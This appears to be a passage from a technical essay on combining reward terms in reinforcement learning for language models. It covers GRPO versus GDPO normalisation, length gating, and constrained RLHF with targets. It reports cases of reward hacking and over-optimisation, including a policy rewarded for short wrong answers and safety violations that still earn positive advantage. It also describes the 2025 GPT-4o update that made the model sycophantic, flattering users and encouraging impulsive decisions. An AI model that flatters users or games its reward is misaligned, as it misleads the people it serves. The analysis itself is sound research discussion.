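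The gate has no effect on groups in which every answer is right, so GRPO still cancels the length term's weight there. GDPO keeps the weight in those groups, which ACOER's adjustable brevity bonus would have needed. The gate and separate normalisation therefore fix problems in different groups, which may be why they worked best together.

### What separate normalisation does to a small penalty

GDPO also changes the advantages in groups that GRPO handled well. In the earlier example of four answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the two longest are right and the penalty is 0.01 points per thousand tokens. Under GRPO, this penalty has little effect in such a group. GDPO divides the length term by its own standard deviation, so the 0.01 cancels out and only the weight applied after normalisation matters. The table shows GDPO's advantages before the batch step. In the last two columns, the length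 term applies only to right answers, either as a deduction or as a bonus of 1 − length/5,000.

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO, weight 1 | GDPO, weight 0.25 | GDPO, weight 1, gated deduction | GDPO, weight 1, gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, wrong | −0.99 | +0.34 | −0.66 | −0.02 | −1.90 |
| 2,000 tokens, wrong | −1.01 | −0.55 | −0.89 | −0.02 | −1.90 |
| 3,000 tokens, right | +1.01 | +0.55 | +0.89 | +0.30 | +2.51 |
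| 4,000 tokens, right | +0.99 | −0.34 | +0.66 | −0.26 | +1.30 |

Switching this reward to GDPO and leaving the weights at 1 would train the model to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. The gated deduction causes a less obvious problem. A wrong answer loses nothing for length, so it gets zero, the best possible score on the length term. Separate normalisation then turns that zero into a reward of nearly one point for being wrong, so a gated term has to be a bonus under GDPO.

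*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts GDPO partly because it prevents one term's scale from dominating another's, and adds that the small constant ε stabilises terms that barely vary. But the constant helps only when the variation is close to zero. If 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format, the sixteenth gets a normalised format score of −3.9, which outweighs a large positive score for correctness.

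Safety terms raise a related problem, because GDPO still adds the normalised terms together. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents for caregiving, points out that a rollout can break a safety rule and still get a positive advantage. If half the group breaks the rule, a violation contributes −1 to the sum. A rollout that is half a standard deviation above average on each of four other terms gains 2 from them, so the sum is positive and training makes the violation more likely.

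Results elsewhere are mostly favourable. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to combine a checklist of whether the picture matches the prompt with a score for human preference. Both improved, by 10.5% and 3.5% respectively, whereas training on either one alone made the other worse. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained captioning models on precision, recall and fluency, and found GDPO better than GRPO. They also argue on theoretical grounds that GRPO cannot distinguish two captions with the same total reward. But if the weights express what the designers want, such captions are equally good and do not need to be distinguished.

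Ye and colleagues also gate on length, penalising captions that are too short or too long, because recall favours long captions and precision favours short ones. A caption keeps its fluency reward only if its length, divided by that of the reference caption, falls between two limits. They preferred this to a gradual penalty, which could pull the policy towards the reference length before the policy had explored alternatives. An overlong caption still earns its precision and recall rewards, so the gate reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it.

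*What Broke & Why* dissents most clearly, describing GDPO as an idea that failed after four logged runs. The book covers work on one or a few GPUs, so the failures it reports may not carry over to larger runs. It agrees with Liu and colleagues about the gate, and advises gating the other terms on correctness when a policy has begun to exploit a reward with several terms.

### Whether to divide at all

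Several groups have found that leaving out the standard deviation works better. This seems to contradict the 0% in the tool-calling experiment, but differences in the kind of reward explain most of the disagreement.

Dividing gives every prompt about the same influence. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The differences in quality are ten times larger in the first group, but the two look alike after division. In the paper's test on open-ended instructions, training improved faster and peaked higher without the division. The paper describes division as often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards.

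Li and colleagues attribute the harm from dividing by a group's standard deviation to noise in the reward. Suppose a learned reward model adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a group whose true quality varies by 1.0, the rewards are mostly signal, and in a group whose true quality varies by 0.1, they are mostly error. Without division, the first group's advantages are about 3.3 times as large as the second's. Division makes them the same size, which gives the error much more influence. When Li and colleagues trained a chat model with a learned reward model, removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by another AI, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On maths with a right-or-wrong reward, removing it made little difference.

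Other findings fit this account. *Save the Good Prefix* found that dividing by the standard deviation could hurt because the standard deviation of its step-based scores sometimes became extremely small. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping the division raised its calibration score by an average of 0.06 in a test on one 8B model.

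The division harms probability forecasts in a different way. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a forecasting model with rewards that are highest, on average, when the model states the probability it actually estimates. These included the Brier score, which penalises squared error. With the division, the forecasts steadily worsened and became too extreme, although the model still favoured the right outcome on about the same share of questions.

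An example shows why. An event has a true chance of 70%, and the policy's forecasts cluster around 70%. If the event happens, raising the forecast slightly improves the score at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it does not, raising the forecast slightly worsens the score at a rate of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. On average the two balance, since 0.7 × 0.6 equals 0.3 × 1.4, and the policy stays where it is. The size of the reward difference carries the information that keeps the forecasts accurate, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it by making both rates equal. Upward pushes then outnumber equally strong downward ones by 70 to 30, so the forecast climbs towards certainty.

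By contrast, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues from theory that dividing speeds up learning when prompts differ widely, and predicts little benefit when only a few similar prompts still produce mixed results. None of this contradicts the tool-calling result, where the terms differed in size because of an arbitrary choice of scale. Division is useful for removing arbitrary differences like that one, but harmful when the differences are meaningful. GDPO divides every term, so the objection about noise applies to it too, and a noisy judge's score may be poorly suited to it.

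### A user-feedback signal in GPT-4o

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed that adding a reward term can weaken an existing one. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. The new version was markedly sycophantic, and it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been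 holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a second term to a reward can weaken the first, even if the first term's weight stays the same. If GRPO normalises the sum of two uncorrelated terms with equal standard deviations, the sum's standard deviation is √2 times that of one term alone, so adding the second cuts the first's contribution to the advantage by about 29%. OpenAI has not published its weights or said how it normalises rewards, so this example shows only how a term could lose influence in its training.

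Like the reward, OpenAI's tests before release did not specifically measure sycophancy. Its trials with a small number of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the results were good, as one would expect of a model trained to earn such ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said that this was the wrong decision.

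### Targets instead of weights

With a fixed weight, a model keeps earning reward for raising a term, however high that term already is. Constrained training replaces the weight with a target. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues applied this to composite rewards for language models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One term measured the reply's overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety to stand in for the true objective.

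When they maximised either term alone, the true objective rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point. Because the two terms are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate turning points. They then trained the model to maximise

*v*₀ + Σ *μᵢ*(*vᵢ* − *θᵢ*)

where *vᵢ* is the average value of term *i*, *θᵢ* its proxy point, and *v*₀ a reward for staying close to the original model. The weights *μᵢ*, called Lagrange multipliers, change during training. Each rises while its term is below target and falls once the term is above it. In the most successful version a multiplier can become negative, so that overshooting the target costs reward.

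This version and a similar one without negative multipliers beat ordinary training with tuned fixed weights, and the first also held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low made performance level off early, and setting them 10% too high brought back the over-optimisation, so the method needs fairly accurate targets. Finding them took either ten training runs or one longer run with a built-in search, and both require measuring the true objective occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues tested only two terms.

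The method's theory guaranteed only that the average of the policies over training would approach the best one, which is little use to a developer who has to release the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the final policy when each secondary objective must meet a minimum level. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces adjustable multipliers with a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected harm exceeds a limit, so designers must choose a penalty large enough to enforce that limit.

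Girgis and colleagues added adjustable multipliers to GRPO, and found that they work poorly if the program adds the terms before normalising. The standard deviation of the sum then depends on every multiplier, so raising one also changes the influence of the others. In the driving task, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance still fell short of the target. Normalising each term first, as GDPO does, raised compliance from 88.7% to 92.8%.

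They also trained Qwen2.5 models on primary-school maths, with brevity as the main objective and targets for correctness and two kinds of valid output. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Training | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 76.8% | 127 |
| Targets, terms added before normalising | 73.1% | 120 |
| Targets, each term normalised first | 88.7% | 257 |
| Targets, with PPO | 89.1% | 328 |

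With GDPO and no targets, the policy lost twelve points of accuracy while its answers became half as long. GDPO with the length term gated on correctness would have been a closer competitor, since Liu and colleagues recommend a gate for this situation. PPO, which does not normalise within groups, did about as well with targets as the best GRPO version, but it requires training a second network.

In the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues also tried a much harsher gate, using the benchmark's own score directly as the reward. That score multiplies the safety checks together, so a single violation makes it zero. On the ordinary test scenes, the model's score fell from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.612 with this reward, but rose to 0.774 when training used a target of 99% for each check. Training with the targets made the car safer but slower, and its progress score fell from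 0.836 to 0.796. The benchmark score is a harsher gate than Liu and colleagues' because a policy that often breaks one rule gets no credit for respecting the others. Liu and colleagues withhold only the bonus for brevity from wrong answers, which doesn't affect the reward that helps the policy learn to solve the problem.
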